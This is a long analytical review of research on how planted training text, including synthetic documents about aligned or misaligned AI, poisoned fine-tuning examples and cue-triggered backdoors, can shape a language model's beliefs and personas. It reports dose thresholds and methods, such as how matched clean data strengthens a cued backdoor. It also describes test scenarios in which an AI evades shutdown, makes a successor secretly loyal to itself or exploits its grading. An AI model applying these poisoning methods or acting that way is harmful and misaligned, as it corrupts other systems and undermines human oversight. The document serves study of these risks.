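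Further training on a narrow set of documents gives planted text several advantages it would not have in pretraining. The first is that it makes up a larger share of each training batch. In *Believe It or Not*, about half the documents in every batch supported the same false claim. If a developer scattered the same 40,000 documents through a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, they would make up 0.0002 per cent of it. With batches of 4 million tokens, one of them would appear about every 60 batches, and on a disputed subject, documents supporting the other side would appear in between.

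The order of training also helps the planted text. In further training, the model sees the contrary text first and the planted text last, so no later training can push the model back towards its old answer before the test. Slocum and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a model that had already been through post-training and did not post-train it again. When Souly and colleagues did train their backdoored model on the opposite behaviour, the backdoor weakened quickly. In pretraining, writing by supporters and opponents of a view is mixed together, and the developer post-trains the model afterwards.

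Narrow training can also disrupt a model's behaviour in ways that make a planted claim more prominent. When the training mixture contained no web pages, the models in *Believe It or Not* brought up the implanted claim even when answering questions only distantly related to it. In *Layer of Truth*, a model trained on data that was 90 per cent poison still gave Marseille as the capital of France late in training, but when asked to explain why, it wrote a forum post requesting travel tips.

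The researchers attribute a fall in their models' common-sense reasoning to the false content. In the 3-billion-parameter model, however, training on correct text alone had lowered the score by 15 to 17 percentage points in the later stages, while the poisoned runs averaged 12 to 16 points below the original. Most of that model's decline probably came from training repeatedly on the same 52 facts, true or false.

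Scattered text might sometimes work better than concentrated text. Early in pretraining, a model has no settled answer to overcome. Souly and colleagues found that poisoned passages had less effect when packed into the same batch, so spreading documents out may increase each one's effect. None of these studies compares a model trained on scattered documents with one trained on the same documents in a concentrated block. For a disputed subject, though, the advantages of concentrated training seem much larger, and even with them 500 documents were usually too few to implant a belief.

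## Pretraining on text about how AI systems behave

Slocum and colleagues implanted their claims in a concentrated block after pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead spread documents through a whole pretraining run and then gave the models ordinary post-training. The documents described AI systems behaving well or badly, and the researchers tested, without a trigger, whether a model trained on them would behave the same way. Of all the experiments, this one comes closest to what people who write for future models hope to do, but it used millions of documents.

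### Fifteen million documents about AI

The researchers first built the test by giving Claude Opus 4.5 passages from writing on AI safety and asking it to invent scenarios in which an AI must choose between two actions. One action is aligned, meaning roughly that it is honest and respects human oversight. The other is misaligned but tempting because it would, for example, help the AI gain resources or avoid being shut down. In one scenario, an AI designing its own successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Claude produced 2,671 questions from essays, company blogs and podcast transcripts, and another 1,503 from a textbook.

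For each of the 2,671 article questions, other language models then wrote thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation. The prompt specified a form, such as a research paper, a news report or a film plot, along with the scenario, the action the AI took and the action it rejected. The models had to explain how the AI's preferences led to the choice, and could not repeat the two options word for word. In one document, laid out as a research paper, an AI that checks code for a data centre finds and reports a subtle security flaw, even though this will lead to an audit of its own work.

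On average, each question had 2,815 documents in which the AI chose well and 2,780 in which it chose badly. The full set contained 14,944,632 documents and about 11 billion tokens, or roughly 740 tokens per document. The researchers generated no documents for the textbook questions so they could test whether the effect carried over to new scenarios.

### What each corpus contained

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents in a last stretch of pretraining called midtraining. One billion of the midtraining tokens were multiple-choice questions, included to familiarize the models with the test format.

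The unfiltered corpus contained whatever the web happened to include about AI. For the filtered corpus, the researchers removed every document that mentioned an AI company, a fictional villain such as HAL 9000 or a technical term such as "large language model". They also removed documents that combined a word like "robot" with a negative word like "kills". The filter removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text and 7.9 per cent of the midtraining text, and the researchers repeated other documents to replace what was lost. The filter was deliberately broad, so it caught a news report on military ethics as well as stories about murderous machines.

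The other two main corpora kept all the unfiltered text and added synthetic documents, about aligned AI in one and misaligned AI in the other. Each addition was 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining, about 1 per cent of the text at each stage. In further runs, the researchers added only 500 million synthetic tokens, all late in training. They either spread these tokens through midtraining or put them in a final extra stage of 1 billion tokens, where they made up half the text.

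### The scores

The misalignment rate is the percentage of questions on which a model picks the misaligned action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt with different wording and option orders. Before post-training, the prompt also told the model it was an AI. The table gives the rate for every corpus, and its figures for models after post-training come from prompts that did not describe the model's role.

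| Corpus | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Unfiltered + aligned AI, throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Unfiltered + aligned AI, midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 | 21.6 |
| Unfiltered + aligned AI, final stage only | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 12.6 |
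| Filtered + aligned AI, throughout | 4.2 | 4.0 | 15.6 | 12.8 |
| Filtered + aligned AI, midtraining only | 2.3 | 0.8 | 20.4 | 16.1 |
| Filtered + aligned AI, final stage only | 2.8 | 1.5 | 11.9 | 9.1 |
| Unfiltered + misaligned AI, throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
| Unfiltered + misaligned AI, midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 | 37.9 |
| Unfiltered + misaligned AI, final stage only | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 39.0 |

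Text about aligned AI, spread throughout pretraining, cut the rate on article questions from 45 to 9 per cent. Text about misaligned AI raised it only to 51 per cent and made almost no difference on the textbook questions. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between rows mean little. The runs were not repeated because each took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips.

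Post-training used 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 judgements of which of two answers was better. It reduced the gap between the unfiltered model and the one trained throughout on aligned AI from 36 percentage points to 22. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 33.5 and 9.3 per cent respectively. Prose without a trigger can therefore have effects that last through post-training, at least when there is this much of it.

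But the post-training had little to do with the behaviour being tested. The aligned model's rate rose slightly during post-training, which Tice and colleagues attribute to safety examples that dealt mainly with toxic or dangerous requests, not with deception or power-seeking. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived under similar conditions because their post-training data did not address the trigger.

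On the article questions, the model with 5.5 billion extra tokens about aligned AI scored 13.2 per cent, close to the scores of two existing open models. Under the same prompt, OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with more extensive training, scored 15.2 per cent, and its predecessor OLMo 2 scored 17.3 per cent. Tice and colleagues leave open whether their documents would still help a model that had much more post-training.

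### Why good examples had more effect than bad ones

Under the simple counting model, the amount of text about dangerous AI already on the web doesn't fully explain why adding more had little effect. If the misalignment rate followed the mix of relevant documents, a fall from 45 to 9 per cent would mean that there was four times as much synthetic text as relevant natural text. The same amount of synthetic text about misaligned AI should then have raised the rate to 89 per cent, but the researchers measured 51 per cent.

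Timing accounts for part of the difference. Documents about misaligned AI raised the rate by 29 points when they came in the final stage, while documents about aligned AI lowered it by 44 points. The models could evidently learn from bad examples, but something weakened the effect when the examples were present throughout training. The model trained that way became markedly less misaligned in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the proportion of bad examples had not changed. Tice and colleagues found no obvious error in their set-up that would explain this. The multiple-choice questions introduced at that point are one possible cause, but the model that first received bad examples in midtraining trained on the same questions, and its rate still rose to 67 per cent.

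A model may also learn the two kinds of character in different ways. It might associate the misbehaving AI with cautionary tales, much as it associates the Floo Network with Harry Potter, and not expect an ordinary AI assistant to act like that. Nobody has tested this. Tice and colleagues note that their positive documents often show an AI considering a misaligned action before rejecting it. They offer this as one reason adding good examples worked better than filtering out text about AI, since a model trained on filtered text has seen few such dilemmas.

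After post-training, the model trained on bad examples throughout was less misaligned than the unfiltered one (27 per cent against 35 per cent). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. The models trained on the same kind of text late showed no such benefit.

The filtered corpus provides the study's only evidence about text written by people. Filtering out writing about AI lowered the misalignment rate by 14 points before post-training but by only 4 afterwards. This gives some support to Anthropic's claim that stories about evil AI affect its models, but the filter also removed neutral and technical writing, so the study can't show which documents were responsible.

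### A persona or a learned answer?

The article questions come close to testing the model on its training documents, because thousands of those documents described the right choice in each scenario. Tice and colleagues answer this objection with the textbook questions, on which the rate fell almost as far, from 40 to 6 per cent. The model had therefore learned more than the answers to particular scenarios.

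But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and they cover many of the same dangers. A model could do well on both by learning to choose whichever option discloses more or defers to human overseers. To check the questions, the researchers gave them to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which chose the misaligned option less than 1 per cent of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99 per cent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI. They treat this as evidence that the test measures obvious misalignment. It also means the two options are easy to tell apart, so a simple rule like this is more likely to work. The researchers acknowledge that single choices between two options are simplistic, and that they measure what a model is inclined to choose rather than what it would carry out.

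The models showed little sign of a new character on a separate personality test. Training on documents about aligned AI lowered their scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of this effect. Traits such as openness and extraversion hardly changed at any stage. Tice and colleagues conclude that the documents may have had a fairly narrow effect on general personality.

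The researchers also tried fiction, using stories that Aaron Silverbook's team curated. One set contained 5,219 out-of-copyright stories (881 million tokens) rewritten to include a kind AI, among them a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The other contained 28,872 stories (346 million tokens) about a virtuous character with a specially invented name. The researchers added each set during midtraining. Both reduced misalignment far less than the scenario documents did. The stories about the invented character seemed to help when the prompt used its name, but only compared with the unfiltered model. The story models had trained on filtered text, which lowers the misalignment rate by itself.

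Tice and colleagues think the scenario documents may have worked better mainly because they resembled the test. They add that much of a novel's text is plot and scenery, and that a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be too small to apply lessons from gentle stories to high-stakes decisions. The rewritten stories did worse despite containing more text than the 500 million tokens of scenario documents that worked in midtraining, which is discouraging for efforts to improve models with fiction.

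A test on a larger model also suggests that the effect is narrow. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens), a second on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through problems in mathematics, coding and similar subjects, with no safety training.

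The three copies ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on text about aligned and misaligned AI scored about the same on most tests, though the misaligned-AI copy did better on one test of concern for human well-being. In tests where the models acted as agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

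Both copies trained on documents did at least as well as the third in the conversational tests, so OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making the topic of alignment more prominent, however the AI in them behaved. If so, an author's subject might matter more than how the AI in her writing behaves. OpenAI also says that 340 million tokens may have been too few or come too late in training.

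### Comparing the dose with one author's output

There were about 7.5 million documents about aligned AI (2,671 × 2,815), 30,000 times as many as the 250 in Souly and colleagues' experiment. They contained 5.5 billion tokens, about 13,000 times the 420,000 in that experiment.

An author who publishes a 2,000-token essay every week for 50 years produces 2,600 essays, or 5.2 million tokens. One who writes 1,000 words every day for 50 years produces 18.25 million words, or about 24 million tokens at four tokens per three words. Both careers are deliberately generous assumptions. The late runs used fewer synthetic documents, and their number in the table is an estimate based on the average length of the documents that OpenAI used, about 1,480 tokens.

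| Body of text | Documents | Tokens | Weekly essayists needed | Daily writers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues' smallest successful dose | 250 | 420,000 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Aligned AI, midtraining or final stage only | About 340,000 | 500 million | 96 | 21 |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 7.5 million | 5.5 billion | 1,060 | 230 |

A smaller amount than the researchers used might have been enough. They report that misalignment rates usually settled early in midtraining. Their first measurement came after 8.4 billion tokens, which would have included about 84 million tokens of synthetic text. If the whole effect was already present by then, the amount needed falls to the output of about 16 weekly essayists or three or four daily writers. However, the rates settled this quickly while the model was training only on the final, most influential part of its corpus.

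*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a follow-up, trained a model on 5.12 million tokens of documents about compassion for animals, almost exactly what the weekly essayist would write in a lifetime. The study compared documents with question-and-answer pairs, but the model given the pairs learned from only about 190,000 relevant tokens, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the text's form from the effect of its amount. The study also trained on the documents in a separate stage after pretraining, which no author can arrange for her essays.

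Before post-training, the misalignment rate in Tice and colleagues' runs seems to have depended most on how recent and how concentrated the synthetic text was. Neither the total number of synthetic tokens nor their share of the whole corpus explains the results. The same 500 million tokens left a misalignment rate of 6.0 per cent when they made up 1 per cent of midtraining, and 0.9 per cent when they made up half of the final stage. Ten times as much text, spread throughout training, left a rate of 9.2 per cent. After post-training, however, the model trained on the most synthetic text did best. No run varied the amount of text while keeping the timing fixed, and Tice and colleagues leave the question of whether a fixed quantity is enough to future work.

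The late runs had only about 125 documents per scenario, fewer than 250. But the scenarios taught much the same lesson, and the models also improved on textbook scenarios that had no documents. The relevant figure is therefore the total number of documents teaching that lesson.

The answer matters a great deal for larger models. If 1 per cent of the corpus is necessary, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 100 billion tokens of such text, about as much as 19,000 weekly essayists would write in their lifetimes. Tice and colleagues generated about 1 billion tokens by machine for roughly $500, so a determined group could produce the text, but it would still have to get all of it into the corpus.

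### Early text in a second experiment

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a much larger advantage for text that appears from the beginning. They inserted a comment into about 10 per cent of ordinary web documents. A language model wrote the comments in the voice of an assistant judging the preceding text by a written set of values. The 51.4 million comments averaged 53 tokens each and added 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55 per cent, to the corpus.

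The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens with the comments included throughout, and another that was given the same comments only in midtraining. They tested both on moral dilemmas that the comments had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them. The model trained with comments throughout took risky options less often and ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values. The model given comments only in midtraining did no better on the dilemmas than a model trained without the comments, but it became more resistant to users who tried to trick it into harmful answers.

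The advantage of early comments in these dilemmas was about 4 percentage points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points in the larger model. Model size and corpus size changed together, so it is unclear which caused the difference. Still, the result weakens the idea that larger models simply absorb such text more easily at any stage. Tice and colleagues' results fit this pattern better than they first appear to, because their model trained with aligned text throughout also beat the midtraining version after post-training.

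An outside author could not copy this method, because each comment followed a special marker that later introduced the assistant's replies, and the post-training examples used the same voice as the comments. The benefits shrank when Minder and colleagues used ordinary replies in post-training instead. None of these follow-ups varied the amount of human-written text about AI in the corpus.

### How few examples it takes to override the text

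Post-training can reverse what a model learned from documents, even when only a small part of the post-training data contradicts them. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described AIs that follow a charter of fair rules, and another described AIs that maximise profit. They trained existing models of 12 billion to 110 billion parameters on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on examples in which the rules and the profit motive led to the same choice.

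After training on 190 million tokens of charter documents, the largest model followed the charter in 90 per cent of the cases where the two motives conflicted. After training on the profit documents instead, it chose profit in 92 per cent. The documents could therefore determine which motive the model followed when fine-tuning had left that open. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2 per cent, with examples that favoured the other motive. With this change, the charter model followed the charter in only 13 per cent of cases, and the profit model chose profit in 46 per cent.

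Across the doses and model sizes tested, changing the fine-tuning examples had more effect than even large changes in the amount of text. No dose up to 50 million tokens affected a 4-billion-parameter model. The setting is artificial, and most results come from one run per condition. But the 164 fine-tuning examples, with fewer than 100,000 tokens by either of the paper's counts, overrode 190 million tokens of text.

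Baines and colleagues also tested two charter rules that appeared in the documents but never in the fine-tuning. The documents raised the largest model's use of these rules from 19 to 53 per cent. The gain was smaller when the researchers replaced worked examples of the rules with general descriptions of AIs that followed them. Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern with their backdoor, but their demonstrations were chat transcripts, not examples within ordinary documents. An essayist who wants models to act on her principles would probably do better to show those principles applied in particular cases than to praise them in general.

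The charter model that had switched to profit could still recall the charter, and in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as the model that followed it. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheaper crew. Asking either model about its principles would not have warned a user of what it would do.

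## Personas acquired from small fine-tuning sets

Baines and colleagues used a few fine-tuning examples to select between two motives that a model had learned from documents. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) changed a model's whole character with a similarly small set, 90 answers to personal questions that each matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. For example, when asked to name a favourite composer, the assistant in the training data chose Wagner, an answer that many people would give and that is harmless by itself.

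### Ninety answers and a list of birds

Each of the 90 questions included an instruction to put the answer between a start marker and an end marker. The researchers mixed them with 3,000 harmless examples of general instructions and school mathematics problems, then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the mixture. The model called itself ChatGPT and behaved normally until a prompt included this unusual formatting instruction. It then answered as Hitler would and became misaligned on subjects the training had not covered.

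Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional misalignment*. When they asked the model its name in the special format, 31 per cent of the replies contained "Hitler". In the same format, 11 per cent of its answers to a standard set of open-ended questions were misaligned. They found nothing unusual without the format, and even with it the persona was incomplete.

The harmless examples seem to have kept the persona from appearing without the cue. According to *Homeopathic Learning*, which summarises the original results, a model trained on the 90 answers alone showed the persona even without the cue. The 90 answers made up 2.9 per cent of the examples in the mixture, and training went through the whole set seven times.

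In a second experiment, which had no cue, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to name birds using 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used. The model began to answer unrelated questions like someone from the nineteenth century. The effect was much weaker in an open-weight model and not significant in Qwen3-8B, so GPT-4.1 may be unusually prone to this kind of generalisation.

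### Selecting a character the model already knows

The proposed explanation is that the model already learned about Hitler and the nineteenth century in pretraining, so these examples add very little information about either. Fine-tuning makes the example answers more probable, and having the model answer as a character who would give all of them is an efficient way to do that.

Ninety answers can together clearly identify one person even if no single answer does. Suppose the odds against the model speaking as Hitler are initially a billion to one, and each of the 90 answers is one and a half times as probable from him as from an ordinary assistant. If the answers are independent evidence, together they multiply the odds in his favour by 1.5⁹⁰, or about 7 × 10¹⁵, bringing them to about seven million to one in his favour. A neural network doesn't literally do this calculation, and the real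 model gave his name in under a third of its replies.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In the original demonstration, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers containing insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with wrong advice on topics like health, law and car maintenance.

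The researchers then examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature became more active in all the misaligned models they examined. In ordinary web text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them.

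Misalignment also emerged when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its outputs. A score contains far less information than a written example, so the details of the bad character probably came from the model itself. Some of these models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

If this account is right, the number of examples needed depends on how clearly they point to a character the model has already learned. The model has to learn that character from a much larger body of text. Few people have been written about more than Hitler, but an essayist with an unusual combination of opinions may not match any character the model has learned.

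### How much of the training set must be bad

Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad answers in training sets of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice (1,500 examples) was subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75 per cent (4,500 examples) was insecure. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5 per cent, although their tests found no misalignment at that level. They do not treat 25 per cent as a minimum, because other poisoning attacks have worked with smaller shares. Because every set was the same size, they also couldn't tell whether the threshold depended on the number of bad examples or their share.

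The thresholds depend heavily on the test prompts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the training data. When the model was instructed to format its answers as Python code, the misalignment rate was 22.3 per cent with 20 per cent insecure code in the training data and 25.0 per cent with 90 per cent. Some misalignment appeared under this instruction with as little as 5 per cent insecure code.

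They found a similar split with recipes. In one training set, 20 per cent of the recipes were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After fine-tuning on this set, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. The subject of fish had become a cue for misaligned answers, although nobody had inserted a special phrase.

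An experiment in an appendix to *Homeopathic Learning* is more useful for separating the effect of the number of bad examples from the effect of their share of the training data, because it keeps the number fixed. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of risky financial advice, with or without 30,000 ordinary instructions and answers. In some runs, they gave the bad examples a particular system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) as a cue. The table shows the percentage of answers that were both coherent and misaligned, which was 4.8 per cent for the original model.

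| Bad examples | Cue on the bad examples | Ordinary examples | With the cue | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | None | None | Not applicable | 19.0 to 25.0 |
| 1,500 | None | 30,000 | Not applicable | 3.4 to 6.4 |
| 1,500 | An instruction to be evil | 30,000 | 49.4 to 54.2 | 3.3 to 5.4 |
| 6,000 | A meaningless tag | 30,000 | 38.7 to 43.5 | At most 3.6 |

The same 1,500 examples misaligned the model when they were its only training data. When they made up 4.8 per cent of the data, they had almost no effect unless they carried a cue. The ordinary examples that made up the rest were unrelated to finance, but they all showed an assistant behaving normally, so they contradicted a misaligned general character but not the response to the cue. The simple counting model predicts this outcome, which is some of the most direct evidence that a few-document result for a backdoor need not apply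 to a default persona.

Each row had only two to four runs, all on one small model. Adding ordinary examples lengthened the training as well as lowering the share of bad advice. An instruction to be evil might encourage bad answers on its own, although the meaningless tag also produced them.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) finds that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, and that the most influential ones differ between models. Two training sets with the same proportion of bad advice could therefore produce quite different results.

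When a small final stage of training has created a broad persona, another small stage can remove most of it. Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps, with four good examples in each. Secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent, and correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. In a similar experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, training on 10,000 helpful conversations left almost no misalignment on ordinary questions and 0.41 per cent when the prompt resembled the original coding tasks.

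### Clean data that strengthens the poison

The main experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* test planted examples that do little alone but install a persona once the researchers add clean data. In the experiment with the old bird names, every poisoned request began with the name Michael and had an obsolete bird name as its answer. The clean requests began with James or Alice, and their answers were names from the same book that are still in use. Neither kind of example contained nineteenth-century opinions.

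Qwen3-8B, when trained on 600 poisoned examples alone, showed a nineteenth-century persona in 8.1 per cent of its answers to general questions that began with the persona's cue, the name "Michael". With 20,000 clean examples added, the rate rose to 71.9 per cent. It reached 77.3 per cent in Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3-4b-it. For the other two names, the rate stayed at or below about 6 per cent in both models.

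These rates are probably too high, because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. A person checked 220 of the answers that the model had counted as showing the persona and found a coherent persona in only 55.5 per cent. Many of the others merely contained archaic fragments. A stricter second rater accepted even fewer. However, the fragments appeared only in replies to Michael, so the cue did have an effect.

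In another experiment, the poisoned examples had no visible connection to the planted behaviour. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, plus 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users. This copy replied in German to 72 per cent of questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. A copy trained on the 5,000 lists alone never answered in German, even after as many training steps.

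This is a case of subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. It normally requires the two models to start from the same parameters, so a human writer could not use it. But the bird names came straight from a book, so the strengthening effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning.

### A minimum number of poisoned examples

The German experiment needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, even with plenty of clean data. The table gives the average results at the end of training with 100,000 clean number lists.

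| Poisoned examples | Share of the training set | German replies to Michael |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.40% | 0% |
| 500 | 0.50% | 18.0% |
| 650 | 0.65% | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 1.5% | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 4.8% | 72.0% |

The share of poisoned examples cannot alone explain these results. When the researchers mixed 1,500 poisoned examples with 400,000 clean ones, the poisoned share was only 0.37 per cent, slightly lower than when 400 examples failed. The model still replied to Michael in German 42 to 62 per cent of the time at its peak in training. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share for backdoors in fine-tuning.

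Dilution did matter when the number of poisoned examples was close to the minimum. With 500 poisoned examples, the highest rates in two runs were 10 and 24 per cent when there were 25,000 clean examples, but 0 and 2 per cent when there were 200,000. The researchers noticed that the behaviour tended to fail when training batches averaged fewer than about one poisoned example. But 1,500 poisoned examples worked below that density, so this isn't a strict rule.

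The minimum number of poisoned examples also varied between models and tasks. Gemma-3-4b-it needed a few thousand poisoned number lists. Qwen3-8B, however, trained on only 100 old bird names and 4,900 current ones, showed the nineteenth-century persona in at least 39 per cent of its answers to Michael. These figures are not a general minimum for persona change, and even the smallest successful set depended on a cue.

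### Why the clean data has to match

General instruction data did not have the same effect. When it replaced all the clean bird names, the persona almost never appeared, and when it replaced all the clean number lists, the model never answered in German. In a third experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant exploiting flaws in how its work was graded. One general instruction dataset raised misalignment under the cue from 6.7 to 9.7 per cent, while closely matched clean data raised it to 15.7 per cent. Unrelated data may therefore slightly strengthen the poisoned behaviour in some cases.

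The researchers explain the pattern with a regression model, which estimates how much each feature of a prompt contributes to the planted trait. In the poisoned bird examples, the task of naming a bird and the name Michael always occur together. Training can link the old-fashioned answers to either one, but links them more easily to the task because it takes up more of the prompt. The persona then doesn't appear in a conversation about immigration, which doesn't involve naming birds. Clean examples, in which prompts with the names James and Alice are answered with modern bird names, rule out the task as the cause, so the old-fashioned answers become linked to Michael.

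In the formula, n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The value q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for data that matches the poisoned task exactly. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to attributing the trait to the task and to the cue, measured in numbers of examples. The strength of the trait when the cue appears in ordinary conversation is

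L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

As an illustration, the researchers use a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, L is about 3 per cent of its full strength. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76 per cent, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3 per cent. With only 250 poisoned examples and 100,000 matched clean ones, L is 14 per cent of its full strength.

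With unlimited matching clean data, the formula becomes n_p/(n_p + c). The repaired counting model has the same form for a trigger with no contrary text, where only the language model's existing tendencies offset the planted documents. Both depend on the number of planted examples, not the size of the rest of the dataset.

The regression is a simplified hypothesis and does not fit every result. It predicts that any number of poisoned examples alone will have almost no effect, but 200,000 poisoned number lists made Gemma-3-4b-it answer Michael in German every time. It also has no term for batches, and its predicted effect rises smoothly between 400 and 500 poisoned examples, where the measured behaviour appeared abruptly.

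### Beliefs behind everyday reactions

The personas discussed so far are historical figures, villains and characters tied to a name. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to an ordinary outlook on life. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, they tested whether a model trained on someone's immediate reactions to everyday events would also acquire the self-beliefs that produced those reactions.

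The team chose three pairs of opposite beliefs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. GPT-4o wrote about 343 short replies from the perspective of each belief, reacting to situations such as a late bus. Words that named a belief appeared in at most 1.2 per cent of the replies. The researchers fine-tuned ten open-weight models, from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on one belief at a time. They used no special trigger, but during training they instructed the models to act as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor.

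The test was a questionnaire with 96 situations and six possible replies to each, one for every belief. The researchers scored each reply by its average log-probability per token and counted the highest-scoring reply as the model's choice. They focused on the 60 questions about things the training had not targeted, such as how the speaker would cope, what they would notice and why they thought an event had happened.

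Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7 per cent of the time on average, as expected with six options. Training raised this to between 31 and 41 per cent. The models still chose other beliefs most of the time, so training shifted their outlook without completely changing their character.

As a control, Wu and colleagues trained models on emotionally neutral replies, and these models didn't show the same shift. None of the questionnaire's 576 replies appeared word for word in the training data. The shift was 39 points where a reply resembled the training text much more than its alternatives did, and still 15 points for the third of questions where this difference was smallest. In a separate analysis, the effect of the trained belief remained after they adjusted for similarity in meaning.

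A general change in mood doesn't fully explain the results either. When a trained model chose a reply with the same positive or negative tone as its training data, it chose the exact belief it was trained on 46 to 52 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. The exception was training on "unlovable", which increased choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable" itself. Clinicians also confused these two negative beliefs more often than any others.

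When the researchers removed the counsellor instruction or replaced it with a standard assistant prompt, the effect fell to between 44 and 88 per cent of its original size. Among the models tested on factual questions, those trained to believe they were incapable were about three to six times as likely to choose "I don't know" as those trained to believe they were capable, on questions both could answer correctly. This is evidence that the models' behaviour changed, as well as their descriptions of themselves.

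A further check suggests the change resembled a coherent human belief less than these results imply. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers subtracted the score each reply received after the neutral prompt "Say something." The shift fell from about 22 points to 6.1 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Much of the original shift apparently came from a preference for certain replies, whatever the situation.

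The researchers also replaced part of one belief's training data, keeping the total the same. The effect weakened as the share of replies expressing the target belief fell to 20 per cent, or about 69 replies. It weakened more when the replacements expressed other negative beliefs than when they were neutral. This could be because contrary text weakens the target belief more than unrelated text does, or because the measure subtracts any shift towards the other negative beliefs. Training on those beliefs would therefore lower the score even if it left the target belief intact.

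### From a fine-tuning set to the open web

The fine-tuning sets in these experiments contained few examples, but those examples made up a large share of a short, final stage of training. The replies in Wu and colleagues' main experiment were the whole training set, and so were the old bird names that changed GPT-4.1. The 90 biographical answers made up 2.9 per cent of their training set. The same share of a 10-trillion-token pretraining corpus would be about 290 billion tokens, whereas 250 essays of 2,000 tokens each would be 0.000005 per cent of that corpus.

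The planted text also came last in training, as the false facts did in *Believe It or Not*, whereas post-training would follow an author's essays. And like the exchanges about car brands, most of these training examples were the assistant's own answers. When Wu and colleagues instead presented the same reactions as the thoughts of a person called Sam, the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 22.0 points to 16.5. It fell to 11.2 when they presented the reactions as examples on a therapy worksheet. Text about other people can therefore affect how a model answers for itself, but here too that text made up the entire training set.

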